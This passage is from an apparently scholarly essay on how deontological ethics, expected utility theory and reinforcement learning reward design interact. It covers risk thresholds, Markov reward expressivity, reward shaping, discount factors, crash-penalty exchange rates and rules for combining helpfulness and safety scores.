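or nearly 8%. A person may therefore shoot the first skier and may shoot the second, but may not shoot both. Huemer thinks this breaks a plausible principle. If one act is permissible whether or not we perform another, and the other is permissible whether or not we perform the first, then it should be permissible to do both.

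The absolutist could judge each shot separately and accept that both are permissible. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which one bullet could kill both skiers. That single shot would exceed the threshold and so be impermissible, yet it is hard to believe that a person may kill two skiers with two bullets but not with one.

Criminal courts face the problem on a larger scale. Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. If a court convicts 10,000 people and is 99% sure of each one's guilt, about 100 of them are probably innocent. Each conviction might meet the standard, but Huemer argues that setting up a system we know will punish innocent people also seems to break the duty.

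Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch suggested applying the threshold separately to each person whose rights are at stake. Neither skier then faces more than a 4% risk of wrongful killing, so shooting both is permissible. But the problem returns when two acts endanger the same person. Huemer adds that this approach permits exposing many people to a risk just below the threshold but forbids exposing one person to a risk just above it. With a 5% threshold, someone may impose independent 4% risks on a hundred people, making it about 98% likely that at least one is harmed, but may not impose a 6% risk on one person.

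Chad Lee-Stronach instead combines lexical utilities with a rule that allows people to ignore very small probabilities. Lazar worries that such rules make decisions depend on how finely people divide up the possibilities. Suppose a firefighter may ignore any possibility with a probability below 1%, and there is a 3% chance that the wind will change and carry a controlled fire into a town. If she treats this as one possibility, she has to take it into account. If she divides it into four equally likely changes of wind, each has a probability of 0.75% and she can ignore them all.

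An absolutist can also cap the value of good outcomes, so that an act certain to kill someone is always forbidden but an act with a small risk of killing can be allowed. In the encyclopedia's example, no number of lives saved can be worth more than 100, while killing an innocent person has a utility of −1,000.

The skier example shows the drawback of this. Suppose first that there is no ceiling and every life saved is worth 5. Shooting one skier has an expected utility of 50 − 0.04 × 1,000 = 10, and shooting both has an expected utility of 20, so the two judgements agree. The duty isn't absolute, though, because saving more than 200 people would justify killing an innocent person. Now suppose that saving n people is worth 100n/(n + 10), which never reaches 100. Saving ten people is still worth 50, but saving twenty is worth only about 67. Shooting one skier still has an expected utility of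 10, but shooting both has an expected utility of about −13.

It would therefore be right to shoot either skier alone but wrong to shoot both. Whether each shot is right would then depend on whether the other is fired, so this isn't quite Huemer's paradox. But the shooter would have to let the ten people on the second path die because she had already saved the ten on the first. If the second ten had been in danger a year later, and she had started counting again from zero, she would have saved them.

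Some deontologists object to averaging altogether. They may think a driver who drives recklessly past a child and misses only by luck has wronged the child, even though the outcome looks the same as if she had driven safely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that expected utility theory can't allow for this if an outcome's utility must stay the same whatever its probability was.

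Lazar agrees that risk can affect how wrong an act is. He thinks that killing an innocent person in war is worse the more likely it was, when the soldier acted, that the victim was innocent. But he would include this in the utility of the killing and still calculate expected utility in the usual way. He argues that changing the utilities can produce any verdict that changing how probabilities count can, so the only question is which change explains the verdict better.

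This keeps the formula but loses its usual support, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which would need preferences about options that can't exist, like the fair toss that Ann is certain to win. Lazar doesn't rely on the theorem. He thinks deontologists may reasonably reject transitivity, completeness and continuity, and he defends weighting reasons in proportion to their probability as the natural starting point.

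### Matching the verdicts and losing the reasons

Even when a theory and its counterpart permit the same acts, they may give different reasons for them. Carla refuses to kill because she thinks people have a right not to be killed, whereas the counterpart only assigns killing a large negative number. Dreier thinks this difference is unimportant because only a moral theory's verdicts matter, and calling an outcome good means little more than that we should choose it. On his view, people who hold the two theories disagree only about notation.

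Portmore rejects this. He notes that a utilitarian, a Kantian and a contractualist, who bases morality on what people could agree to, might approve the same acts and still disagree about what makes them right. He recommends consequentialising because he finds it compelling that people should always be allowed to bring about the best outcome. Schroeder points out that Portmore's argument is incompatible with Dreier's, because a theory can't be more or less attractive than its counterpart if the two are the same theory.

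Schroeder answers Dreier with an example from Robert Nozick. Suppose a theory requires us to maximise the happiness of all living beings but never to sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and we can trade one being's happiness for another's, whereas the prohibition either forbids an act or doesn't. Someone who holds this theory can reasonably say that only happiness, not the prohibition, measures goodness. Kamm similarly bases constraints on the idea that people are inviolable. A penalty for violations doesn't capture what she values, because we can make violations more or less frequent but can't make a person more inviolable.

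In a passage that Schroeder quotes, Colyvan and colleagues accept that their models misrepresent, or at least obscure, the justifications that deontologists would give.

A counterpart that ranks every possible act under every possible set of probabilities can leave out the reasons without changing what anyone does. But nobody writes down such a complete ranking. People choose numbers that fit a limited set of verdicts, then use those numbers in other cases.

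Carla's refusal to kill one person to prevent two killings is consistent with a penalty of 3, 10 or 1,000 for killing. Suppose she now considers an act that would certainly prevent two killings but has a 10% chance of killing a bystander. The expected penalty is 0.3, 1 or 100, compared with 2 for doing nothing. She should act under either of the smaller penalties but not under the largest. We can't tell from her original refusal which penalty is right, so we would have to ask why she refused. If she objects only to using someone's death as a means, for example, a risk to a bystander may worry her much less.

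People who follow the same rule for different reasons may also act differently in unfamiliar situations. Two people might always keep their promises, one because she thinks breaking a promise wrongs the person who relied on it, and the other because reliable people get more help in return. The same utility penalty for broken promises describes both of them. But if each privately promises a dying man to look after his garden, only the first has a reason to do it once he is dead.

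A penalty for breaking promises can also give an agent a reason to avoid making them. Suppose a care robot loses 10 points whenever it breaks a promise, and it expects to break one in fifty. Each promise then carries an expected penalty of 0.2 points, so the robot will avoid making promises whose benefits are worth less than that. It could avoid the penalty entirely by never promising anything. Its designers may have meant only that it should keep its promises, without considering whether it should be reluctant to make them.

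*The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* makes the stronger claim that Kantian ethics and Aristotle's virtue ethics have no true consequentialist counterpart. If we leave out some of the features that these theories use to judge acts, the verdicts no longer match, but if we include them all, the result is no longer a substantive form of consequentialism. For instance, someone who thinks that visiting a sick friend is right only if done out of friendship must include the motive in the outcome. The resulting ranking may give the right verdicts, but she has to decide whether the visit was right before she can rank the outcomes.

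### Reinforcement learning and utilitarianism

Engineers who hope to build AI systems that follow any set of values need something like the claim that every theory has a counterpart. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, calls one version of this hope the "simple thesis". It holds that researchers can first solve the technical problem of making a system follow values reliably, and people can then load whatever values they like. Some who hold the thesis also infer that the philosophical questions can wait.

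Gabriel doubts that the technical and moral problems are entirely separate. He expects reinforcement learning systems to be easier to align with moral theories that also call for maximising a total, such as act utilitarianism, under which the right act is whichever creates the most happiness. He is less sure how engineers could use reinforcement learning for theories that require only that people have enough of certain goods, or for theories based on rights.

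He mentions one attempt to loosen the structure. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed "quantilizers", which make a system indifferent between the outcomes in a top tier, so it can do less than the best. This doesn't by itself protect anyone's rights, because a plan that kills an innocent person might score high enough to be in the top tier.

Gabriel also thought in 2020 that Kantian and contractualist theories would be especially difficult to build into AI, because a system would need to understand what a reason is and test it. Language models can now discuss moral reasons at length, so this obstacle looks smaller, although a system that can discuss a reason won't necessarily act on it. He concluded that the methods we use to build AI may influence which values we can give it, so researchers who want systems open to many values will have to design for that deliberately.

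Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, goes much further. She argues that reinforcement learning "smuggles in" hedonistic act utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most pleasure. On her account, the learning system and the utilitarian both aim at a good defined from outside the agent, and both try to maximise it over the long run with limited knowledge. Both also work out what to do from a signal that isn't itself moral, reward for the system and pleasure for the utilitarian. She expects the objection that these are different kinds of "utilitarian", and replies that the mathematics of reinforcement learning represents the logic of act utilitarianism.

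The word "hedonistic" is the weakest part of this claim. A chess program might receive a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, but its engineers could just as easily reward it for losing. Neither reward scheme measures how much pleasure the program or its opponent gets from the game. Treating reward as pleasure repeats the confusion between decision utility and experienced utility. Even if reward were the program's own pleasure, maximising it would make the program an egoist, and Roff herself says utilitarianism isn't egoism. To build a hedonistic utilitarian, engineers would have to measure the pleasure of everyone the system affects and use the total as its reward, a choice of values that the mathematics doesn't require.

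The word "utilitarianism" doesn't fit every reward function either. Suppose a system loses 10 points for every lie it tells and nothing for lies that other people tell. It won't lie to stop two people from lying, although a utilitarian who thought lies were bad in themselves would. Reinforcement learning can therefore represent a constraint that depends on who acts. Roff mentions forms of utilitarianism in which value depends on the agent's point of view, and she could call this system utilitarian in that sense. But on such a broad definition, Carla is a utilitarian too, and the charge of utilitarianism is much less worrying.

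What remains of Roff's argument is close to Gabriel's. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that a system should maximise one quantity, summed over time and averaged over chance. Those assumptions exclude part of Carla's duty. For example, suppose a delivery robot loses one point for each promise it breaks, and its state records every promise. It can either break one promise today or keep that promise and be forced to break two tomorrow. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, it loses 1 point by breaking one today and 1.8 points by breaking two tomorrow, so it breaks its promise today.

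If Carla's duty were about promises, she would keep today's promise, because she gives extra weight to whatever she is doing now. The engineers could imitate this by setting the discount factor below one half, but then anything that happened a week later, good or bad, would count for less than a hundredth of its value. Making the penalty larger wouldn't help, because the penalty for each of tomorrow's broken promises would grow by the same factor.

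Options don't fit the standard method either. This may not matter for the robot's own choices if it has no interests to sacrifice, but it matters more when a system advises people. An assistant rewarded for the total enjoyment its advice produces will always tell the user to give away the theatre ticket, along with anything else that someone else would enjoy even slightly more. Lazar worries that future AI agents will all be consequentialists unless philosophers work out a decision theory for deontologists.

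Designers can also place a constraint outside the reward. Gabriel considers this perhaps the most promising approach to rights, but notes that designers must specify the constraints completely in advance and that systems tend to respect them only approximately. In one common form, designers look for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected number of violations is below a limit.

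Such a limit is a risk threshold, so the problem of the two skiers applies here too. If each delivery has a 0.04 chance of breaking a promise and the limit is 0.05, the robot may make one delivery but not two, unless the count of risk restarts between them. A limit of 0.05 per day allows about 18 broken promises a year, but 0.05 per year allows about one every twenty years. The designers have to choose the period, and a duty never to break a promise gives them no basis for the choice.

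## What a single reward signal can express

Carla's duty was hard to build into the delivery robot because standard reinforcement learning scores a whole history by adding up a reward for each step, with later rewards given less weight. Expected utility theory doesn't require this, since a person's utility for a week needn't be the sum of her utilities for the seven days.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. He called this the "reward hypothesis". In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) explain that if the hypothesis is true, and if intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, as John McCarthy claimed, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. The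 hypothesis would also secure expressive neutrality, since a designer could write down anyone's goals as rewards.

### The extra axiom

Bowling and colleagues begin with preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over lotteries between histories. If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, the hypothesis is true in a weak sense. Each history has a utility, and we can define the reward for a step as the change it makes to the history's utility. If a holiday is worth 5 after one day and 12 after two, the second day's reward is 7, and the rewards add up to the utility of the whole holiday.

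However, this reward can depend on everything that has happened so far, and a system with limited memory may be unable to calculate it. Engineers usually want a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. To guarantee one, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Let A and B be two possible futures, and let t·A be the history in which a step t comes first and A follows. In terms of utility, the axiom requires that

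u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that may depend on the step. The step can make the difference between the two futures matter less, but it can't reverse which of them is better.

The axiom can also be stated without utilities. If γ(t) is 1, a person must be indifferent between a coin toss for t·A or B and a coin toss for t·B or A. Both tosses give her an even chance of each future and an even chance of the extra step, so all that differs is which future the step comes before. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if we can represent them by a utility function of the form

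u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for the step and h is the rest of the history.

Many ordinary preferences break the fifth axiom. Suppose a robot cooks lunch and dinner for a man who likes soup and pasta equally but doesn't want the same meal twice in a day. After soup for lunch, he prefers pasta for dinner, so the axiom implies that a pasta dinner is better than a soup dinner considered on its own. But after pasta for lunch he prefers soup, which implies the opposite, and no choice of γ(t) resolves the conflict.

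His preference is not irrational, and it is compatible with the other four axioms. Keeping a promise, returning a favour and taking turns have the same structure, because what is best now depends on what happened earlier. The fifth axiom is therefore better understood as a limit on what Markov rewards can represent than as a further requirement of rationality.

### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

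Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already found a case of this kind by a different route. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and can convey it to a learning system, Bob, only by choosing his rewards. They consider three definitions of a task:

- A set of acceptable policies, which should all earn more than the unacceptable ones.
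- An ordering of policies from better to worse, which may leave some pairs unranked.
- An ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. Alice might want Bob to reach a goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that to reach a halfway point within twenty.

They prove that each definition allows tasks that no Markov reward can express. Their simplest example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that choose a different action in each state. The cooking robot faces this task if its state records only whether it is making lunch or dinner.

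Let the rewards for soup and pasta be a and b at lunch, and c and d at dinner. Assume that lunch and dinner alternate forever, whatever the robot cooks. With lunch first and a discount factor of 0.9 per meal, the lunches have a total weight of 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …, or about 5.26, and the dinners have a total weight of about 4.74.

| Lunch | Dinner | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | Pasta | Yes | 5.26a + 4.74d |
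| Pasta | Soup | Yes | 5.26b + 4.74c |
| Soup | Soup | No | 5.26a + 4.74c |
| Pasta | Pasta | No | 5.26b + 4.74d |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to 5.26(a + b) + 4.74(c + d), and so do those of the two unacceptable policies. If both acceptable policies had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, their total would be larger, so no choice of a, b, c and d can express the task.

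The totals may differ if the robot's cooking affects which state comes next, for example if a large lunch makes the man skip dinner. But according to Abel and colleagues, the task remains impossible for any discount factor and any rule for moving between the states. They argue that, with Markov rewards, whether an action is optimal in one state can't depend on which optimal action the robot takes in the other state. So if soup and pasta can each be optimal at both meals, serving soup twice and serving pasta twice must also be optimal.

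The robot's designer could settle for rewarding one acceptable policy, for example by giving 1 point for soup at lunch and 1 for pasta at dinner. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal under some Markov reward. If training always found the optimal policy, the man would be satisfied.

But training often falls short of the best policy, which is why Skalse and Abate want a reward to rank all policies correctly. The designer's rewards give 5.26 for soup twice, which would not make the man happy, and nothing for pasta followed by soup, which would. The designer also had to favour one acceptable policy over another. That hardly matters with soup and pasta, but if the robot were assigning a morning and an afternoon appointment to two patients, the designer would have to choose which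 patient always goes first.

Abel and colleagues tested how common such failures are by generating 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Random tasks may not resemble the tasks people want done, so we can't infer from these results how often designers will run into the problem.

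Alice can at least check in advance whether a suitable reward exists. Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that, for a task in a known environment, either finds such a reward or reports that there isn't one. But a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even if no single reward works in all of them, so Alice may need to know exactly where Bob will be working.

Another of their impossible tasks involves two policies that differ only in a state the system never reaches. Bowling and colleagues reject this counterexample because they assume that policies with the same possible histories are equally good. Someone who cares about character might disagree. Suppose two security robots guard a building that nobody ever breaks into, and only one would attack an intruder. Their histories are identical, so neither a reward function nor a utility function over histories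 can rank the peaceful robot higher.

### Priorities, risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate find that Markov rewards can't express most tasks in each of three broad classes. The first class involves several objectives, each with its own reward. They prove that a single reward can reproduce a rule for combining the objectives only if the rule is equivalent to adding up their expected returns with fixed weights. This excludes giving one objective lexical priority, maximising the lowest return, and maximising one return while keeping another above a minimum, except in special cases where the objectives don't really compete.

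For example, a hospital robot might do four jobs a day in the east ward, four in the west ward, or two in each. A manager who wants to help the worse-off ward as much as possible prefers the third plan. But if a job is worth v in the east ward and w in the west, the plans are worth 4v, 4w and 2v + 2w. The third value is halfway between the other two, so it can't be higher than both.

Defenders of a single reward can reply that some of these rules are unreasonable because they break the standard axioms. Bowling and colleagues make this point about limits on expected violations. Suppose a robot must choose the plan with the highest expected benefit among those with at most 0.1 expected broken promises. A cautious plan has a benefit of 5 and breaks none, while a bold plan has a benefit of 8 and 0.2 expected broken promises, so the robot must choose the cautious one. Now suppose a coin toss decides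 whether the robot goes out at all. The cautious plan's expected benefit falls to 2.5, while the bold plan's falls to 4 and its expected broken promises fall to 0.1. The bold plan is now within the limit, so the robot must choose it instead, and this reversal breaks the independence axiom.

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) leaves open whether such cases count against the objectives or against the axioms. The reversal looks like a fault in the robot's rule, which permits the bold plan only because the robot might stay at home. It is harder to fault the manager for wanting to help both wards.

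The result about risk doesn't depend on this dispute, because Markov rewards exclude even the kind of caution that expected utility theory represents with a curved utility function. Suppose a courier's utility for delivering n parcels is the square root of n. The first parcel adds 1 to her utility, but the second adds only 0.41. A Markov reward has to give the same amount for delivering a parcel in a given state whether or not the courier has already delivered one, so it can't match her utilities unless the state records the number of deliveries.

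Skalse and Abate prove this for all the standard curves economists use. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank every conceivable trajectory the same way, the returns from one are a positive affine transformation of the returns from the other. A designer therefore can't make a system cautious by choosing a new reward whose returns are a curved function of the original returns. This is possible in some environments, such as those where each state has only one possible past, but the designer would have to know the environment in detail, and the reward might not work anywhere else.

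Their third class consists of "modal" tasks, which concern what a system could do as well as what it does. For example, a robot might be required to always be able to return to its starting point. In any given building, a designer can express this by listing the places from which the robot couldn't get back and penalising it for entering them. But no single ordinary reward expresses the requirement in every building, because an ordinary reward doesn't change when a door that used to open from both sides starts locking behind the robot.

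Such instructions are useful when designers don't fully trust their model of the environment. A robot might learn that a staircase is safe because it never fell there in a simulation that underestimated the risk. Telling it to avoid places from which it could easily fall would protect it better than penalising only actual falls.

### Adding memory, and other ways to state a goal

The usual fix is to include more of the history in the state. If the cooking robot's state at dinner records what it served at lunch, the designer can give 1 point for serving something different, which makes both acceptable policies optimal. Similarly, the courier's state can record how many parcels she has delivered. A language model that receives one score for a complete answer avoids the problem within that answer, because the score can depend on all of the text.

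A reward that takes the whole history into account still ranks policies by an average over histories, so it can't express the manager's rule for the two wards or the risk function in Buchak's theory. That function violates the independence axiom however much the system remembers.

Memory also makes learning much harder. With 20 possible combinations of observation and action at each step, there are about ten trillion possible ten-step histories. A system that treated each one as a separate state would almost never encounter the same state twice, so it could learn little from experience. Designers therefore have to choose which parts of the past the system remembers. A robot that remembers lunch but not yesterday's dinner can vary the man's meals within a day but not from one day to the next, even if he would like both.

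*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) uses several rewards instead of adding memory. A policy is acceptable if its expected return on each reward is above a minimum. The meal task needs only two rewards, one that adds a point for each serving of pasta and one that subtracts a point. With the same discount factor as before, the four policies have pasta totals of 0, 4.74, 5.26 and 10. If the minimums are 2 for the first reward and −8 for the second, only the two policies that serve pasta once a day pass.

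Miura proves that some set of rewards and minimums can do this for any set of policies that don't act at random, as long as no unacceptable policy visits the same states and takes the same actions as often as an acceptable one. Random policies are harder to handle. A robot that tosses a coin before every meal has an expected pasta total of 5, so it passes both tests, but it serves the same meal twice on about half of days.

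Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying goals in reinforcement learning. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they worked out whether one formalism could express every ranking of policies that the other could. Four of the more practical ones are shown below, each with a goal it can't express:

| Formalism | How it scores a policy | A goal it can't express |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Expected discounted sum of rewards | Acting differently in two states |
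| Reward machine | The same, but rewards can depend on a limited memory | Reaching a door eventually, no matter how slowly |
| Long-run average | Average reward per step, over unlimited time | Behaving well during a short initial period |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a statement about the whole trajectory is true | A strict ranking of three fixed policies where nothing is random |

In the door example, a robot that has a one-in-a-million chance of trying the door at each step will eventually get through, while one that never tries will not. Discounted rewards give these two robots nearly the same score, because getting through a million steps from now is worth almost nothing.

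No formalism in the table can express everything the others can. Some of the 17 can express far more than others, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive ones is practical to optimise in general. One of the more expressive formalisms needs a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state, or ten million for an environment with 1,000 states and ten actions. A designer who chooses a workable formalism therefore excludes some goals before anyone has said what the goals are.

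### The discount factor as a judgement about time

Abel and colleagues treat the discount factor as part of the environment, and sometimes it does describe a fact about the world. If a task has a 1% chance of ending at each step, a discount factor of 0.99 accounts for the chance that a later reward never arrives. Engineers also discount to keep the total reward finite when a task goes on forever. But if an engineer picks 0.99 for a task that won't end, the system will act as though later benefits and harms matter less.

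Small changes in the discount factor have large effects over long periods. The table shows how much of its weight a reward keeps after a delay:

| Delay in steps | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.99 | Discount factor 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | Almost nothing | 0.004% | 37% |

Suppose a maintenance robot can gain 1 point now by skipping an inspection, but skipping it will cause a failure worth −100 points 1,000 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.999 per step, the failure counts for about −37 points now, so the robot carries out the inspection. With a discount factor of 0.99, the failure counts for only −0.004, and the robot would skip the inspection unless the penalty for failure were more than about 23,000 points. Two engineers who agree on how bad the failure is could therefore build robots that make opposite choices,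 because they chose different discount factors.

The effect of a discount factor also depends on the length of a step. At 0.99, a reward loses half its weight every 69 steps, which is 69 seconds for a robot that makes one decision a second. If faster hardware allows ten decisions a second and nobody changes the discount factor, the weight halves about every seven seconds. The engineers would have to raise the factor to about 0.999 to keep the same balance between sooner and later rewards, though they might see the upgrade as purely technical.

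In Bowling and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, the discount comes from the person's preferences and can vary from step to step. They cite Silviu Pitis's 2019 argument that a fixed discount factor can't capture every preference we might consider rational. Pitis returned to time preferences in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), whose title gives its main result.

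An example shows why such objectives are hard to combine. Suppose a forest manager discounts timber by a factor of 0.9 a year and wildlife by 0.99, and values a unit of each equally today. Her current plan gives a unit of timber fifty years from now a weight of 0.005 and a unit of wildlife a weight of 0.605, so wildlife counts for about 117 times as much. But if the system carrying out her plan has no record of how much time has passed, it will value the two equally when the fiftieth year arrives. It can follow the original plan only if its reward depends on how many years have passed.

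### Which changes to a reward are harmless

Designers often add extra rewards to help a system learn, a practice called reward shaping. For example, a robot that earns points only when it reaches a door may wander for a long time before it earns any, so a designer might also reward it for getting closer. These extra rewards can change what the system ends up doing.

Suppose the robot gets 3 points for going through the door, which ends the task, and the discount factor is 0.9. The designer adds 1 point for every step towards the door and nothing for steps away from it. From one step away, going through the door now earns 3 + 1 = 4 points. But stepping back and forth forever earns 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, or about 4.74 points, so the robot earns more by never going in.

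A method called potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell developed in 1999, avoids this. The designer gives each state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step. Over a whole trajectory, the extra rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every term except −Φ(s₀) cancels, provided that the potentials are bounded and the potential is 0 wherever the task ends. The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount and doesn't change how the policies rank.

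For the robot, let the potential be minus the number of steps to the door. The robot now loses 0.8 points when it moves from one step away to two, and earns 1.1 when it moves forward again. Going through the door still earns 4 points in total, but moving back and forth forever earns only 1. The difference is 3 points, the same as before the designer added shaping.

Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number also preserves the order of policies, but adding a constant to the reward at every step may change it, as in the example of the delivery robot with a short and a long route. Applying a nonlinear function to the returns or changing the discount factor can change the order too, as can most bonuses that don't cancel out.

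Harmless shaping stays harmless only if the bonuses are calculated with the robot's actual discount factor. Suppose the designer calculates them with a factor of 0.9 and later raises the robot's discount factor to 0.99, to make it more far-sighted, without recalculating the bonuses. The bonuses then no longer cancel. Going through the door still earns 4 points, but stepping back and forth forever earns about 14.5, so the robot stays outside.

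## Weights, scales and exchange rates chosen by designers

Rescaling all the rewards together is harmless, but rescaling only some of them can change how policies rank. Suppose a self-driving car earns 1 point for each kilometre it travels and loses 100 points for each crash. If the next kilometre carries a probability p of a crash, driving it has an expected reward of

1 − 100p,

which is positive whenever p is below 1%. The car will therefore keep driving through fog or past a school unless it expects to crash more than once in every 100 kilometres. The engineer who chose these numbers may only have meant that a crash is much worse than a delay. But the ratio between the two rewards is an exchange rate between distance and crashes, and the car will act on it everywhere it drives.

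### Crash penalties in driving research

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) worked out such exchange rates for published reward functions. They reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving and studied ten in detail, asking the researchers for whatever the papers left out. Nine of the ten gave enough information to calculate the total reward for a journey.

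They first compared a car that stays parked with one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Presumably everyone would prefer the parked car, yet seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher. This happens whenever the points for half a journey exceed the crash penalty. On a ten-kilometre trip at 1 point per kilometre, a crash halfway scores 5 − 100 = −95 with the penalty above, but would score 5 − 4 = 1 with a penalty of 4.

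The second comparison uses the continuity axiom. Knox and colleagues added a successful trip and calculated the chance of success, p, at which setting out is exactly as good as staying parked:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

where G is the total reward for a journey. For the car in the example, 0 = 10p − 95(1 − p), so p is about 0.905. At that rate it completes 9.5 trips for every crash and covers half of the trip that ends in one. That comes to ten trips' worth of driving, or 100 kilometres, per crash.

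Knox and colleagues compared the published figures with rough estimates for American drivers. They found that under even the most cautious of the nine reward functions, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old and still be acceptable. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply. The estimates for human drivers also count only collisions reported to the police, but unreported collisions are unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

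Researchers have a reason to keep the penalty low. A car that has barely begun to learn crashes constantly, and a realistic penalty would teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the penalty can start low and rise to its true value as the driving improves. The low starting penalty is then an engineering choice, because it no longer affects what the finished car is trained to do. If the designers never raise it, the finished car is left with a tolerance for crashes that no one has justified.

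All eight research teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had set their weights by trial and error, adjusting them until the car drove satisfactorily. This makes some sense, since people can often judge driving better than they can judge numbers. But weights chosen this way suit the roads and the length of training used in the tests, and may lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Trial and error also lets whoever watches the test drives decide how much risk to impose on pedestrians to save passengers time, which is a disputed value judgement.

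Adding up the separate rewards involves judgements too. If a taxi earns points in proportion to its progress, one that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues would rather use the second. Rewards can also overlap, so a designer who penalises both collisions and repair costs counts damage to the car twice, even if each penalty looks reasonable alone.

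They suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the designer can add outcomes without inventing weights. Government agencies already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation's figure was $11.6 million per life. If driving another kilometre is worth $1 to the passengers, the car may take up to a 1 in 11.6 million risk of killing someone to drive it. Because the figure is stated, people can object to it, for example on the grounds that what someone will pay for safety depends on how much money they have, or that pedestrians bear a risk for the passengers' benefit. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that driving researchers put too little effort into designing rewards, which includes resolving conflicts between objectives.

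### Sums, products and minimums

A designer also has to choose a rule for combining scores. Imagine that two graders mark a chatbot's answers from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness and one for safety:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.27 | 0.3 |
| Q | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.1 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

P has the higher sum, but Q has the higher product and the higher minimum. Under the sum, 0.1 of safety is always worth 0.1 of helpfulness. Under the product, the exchange rate depends on the answer. An extra 0.1 of safety would add 0.09 to P's product and an extra 0.1 of helpfulness only 0.03, so safety is worth three times as much for P. Under the minimum, making P more helpful doesn't change its score.

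Each rule also depends on the scales differently. If the safety grader marked out of 2 instead of 1, the sums would be 1.5 for P and 1.65 for Q, so Q would win. Q would still have the higher product, because both products would double. But the minimums would be 0.6 for P and 0.55 for Q, so P would win under that rule. Adding 1 to every original safety score doesn't change the order of the sums but reverses the order of the products, which become 1.17 for P and 0.85 for Q. A designer who uses the product therefore has to decide what counts as zero safety, and one who uses the minimum has to decide which level of safety is as good as a given level of helpfulness.

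When OpenAI trained GPT-5, it multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score to get the reward. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that a severe violation of the content policy scores 0 for safety, so the answer earns no reward however helpful it is. A refusal can still score well for helpfulness if it includes an explanation and offers safe alternatives. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as making the model as helpful as possible within the limits of the safety policy.

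The product only partly matches that aim. Under their formula, an answer with a helpfulness of 1 and a minor violation that lowers safety to 0.7 earns 0.7, more than a fully compliant answer with a helpfulness of 0.6. Averaging over chance can also favour a less safe way of answering. One that scores 0.9 for helpfulness, but is severely unsafe one time in ten and perfectly safe otherwise, earns 0.81 on average, more than one that is always safe and scores 0.8 for helpfulness, which earns 0.8.

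Yuan and colleagues report that, in a controlled comparison with a model trained to refuse, the new training made answers safer when a request could serve good or bad ends. The comparison tested the whole approach, so it isn't evidence that multiplying works better than another rule. Multiplying has a sound engineering purpose because it stops a model from earning a high reward through useless refusals or dangerous help. How much usefulness should make up for a borderline violation is a value judgement, on which a virologist and a biosecurity officer might well disagree.

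Some designers use different rules for different criteria. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, gives partial credit for good features through a weighted sum, but removes all of that credit if a serious mistake is confirmed. This rule is closer to a moral constraint than a large penalty would be, because no number of good features can outweigh the mistake.

Even when a designer states a weight, training may not produce the priority it seems to express. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for keeping within 4,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Keeping answers short is easier to learn than getting them right. With the weight on correctness held at 1, reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5 hardly changed how often the model exceeded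 the limit. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference.

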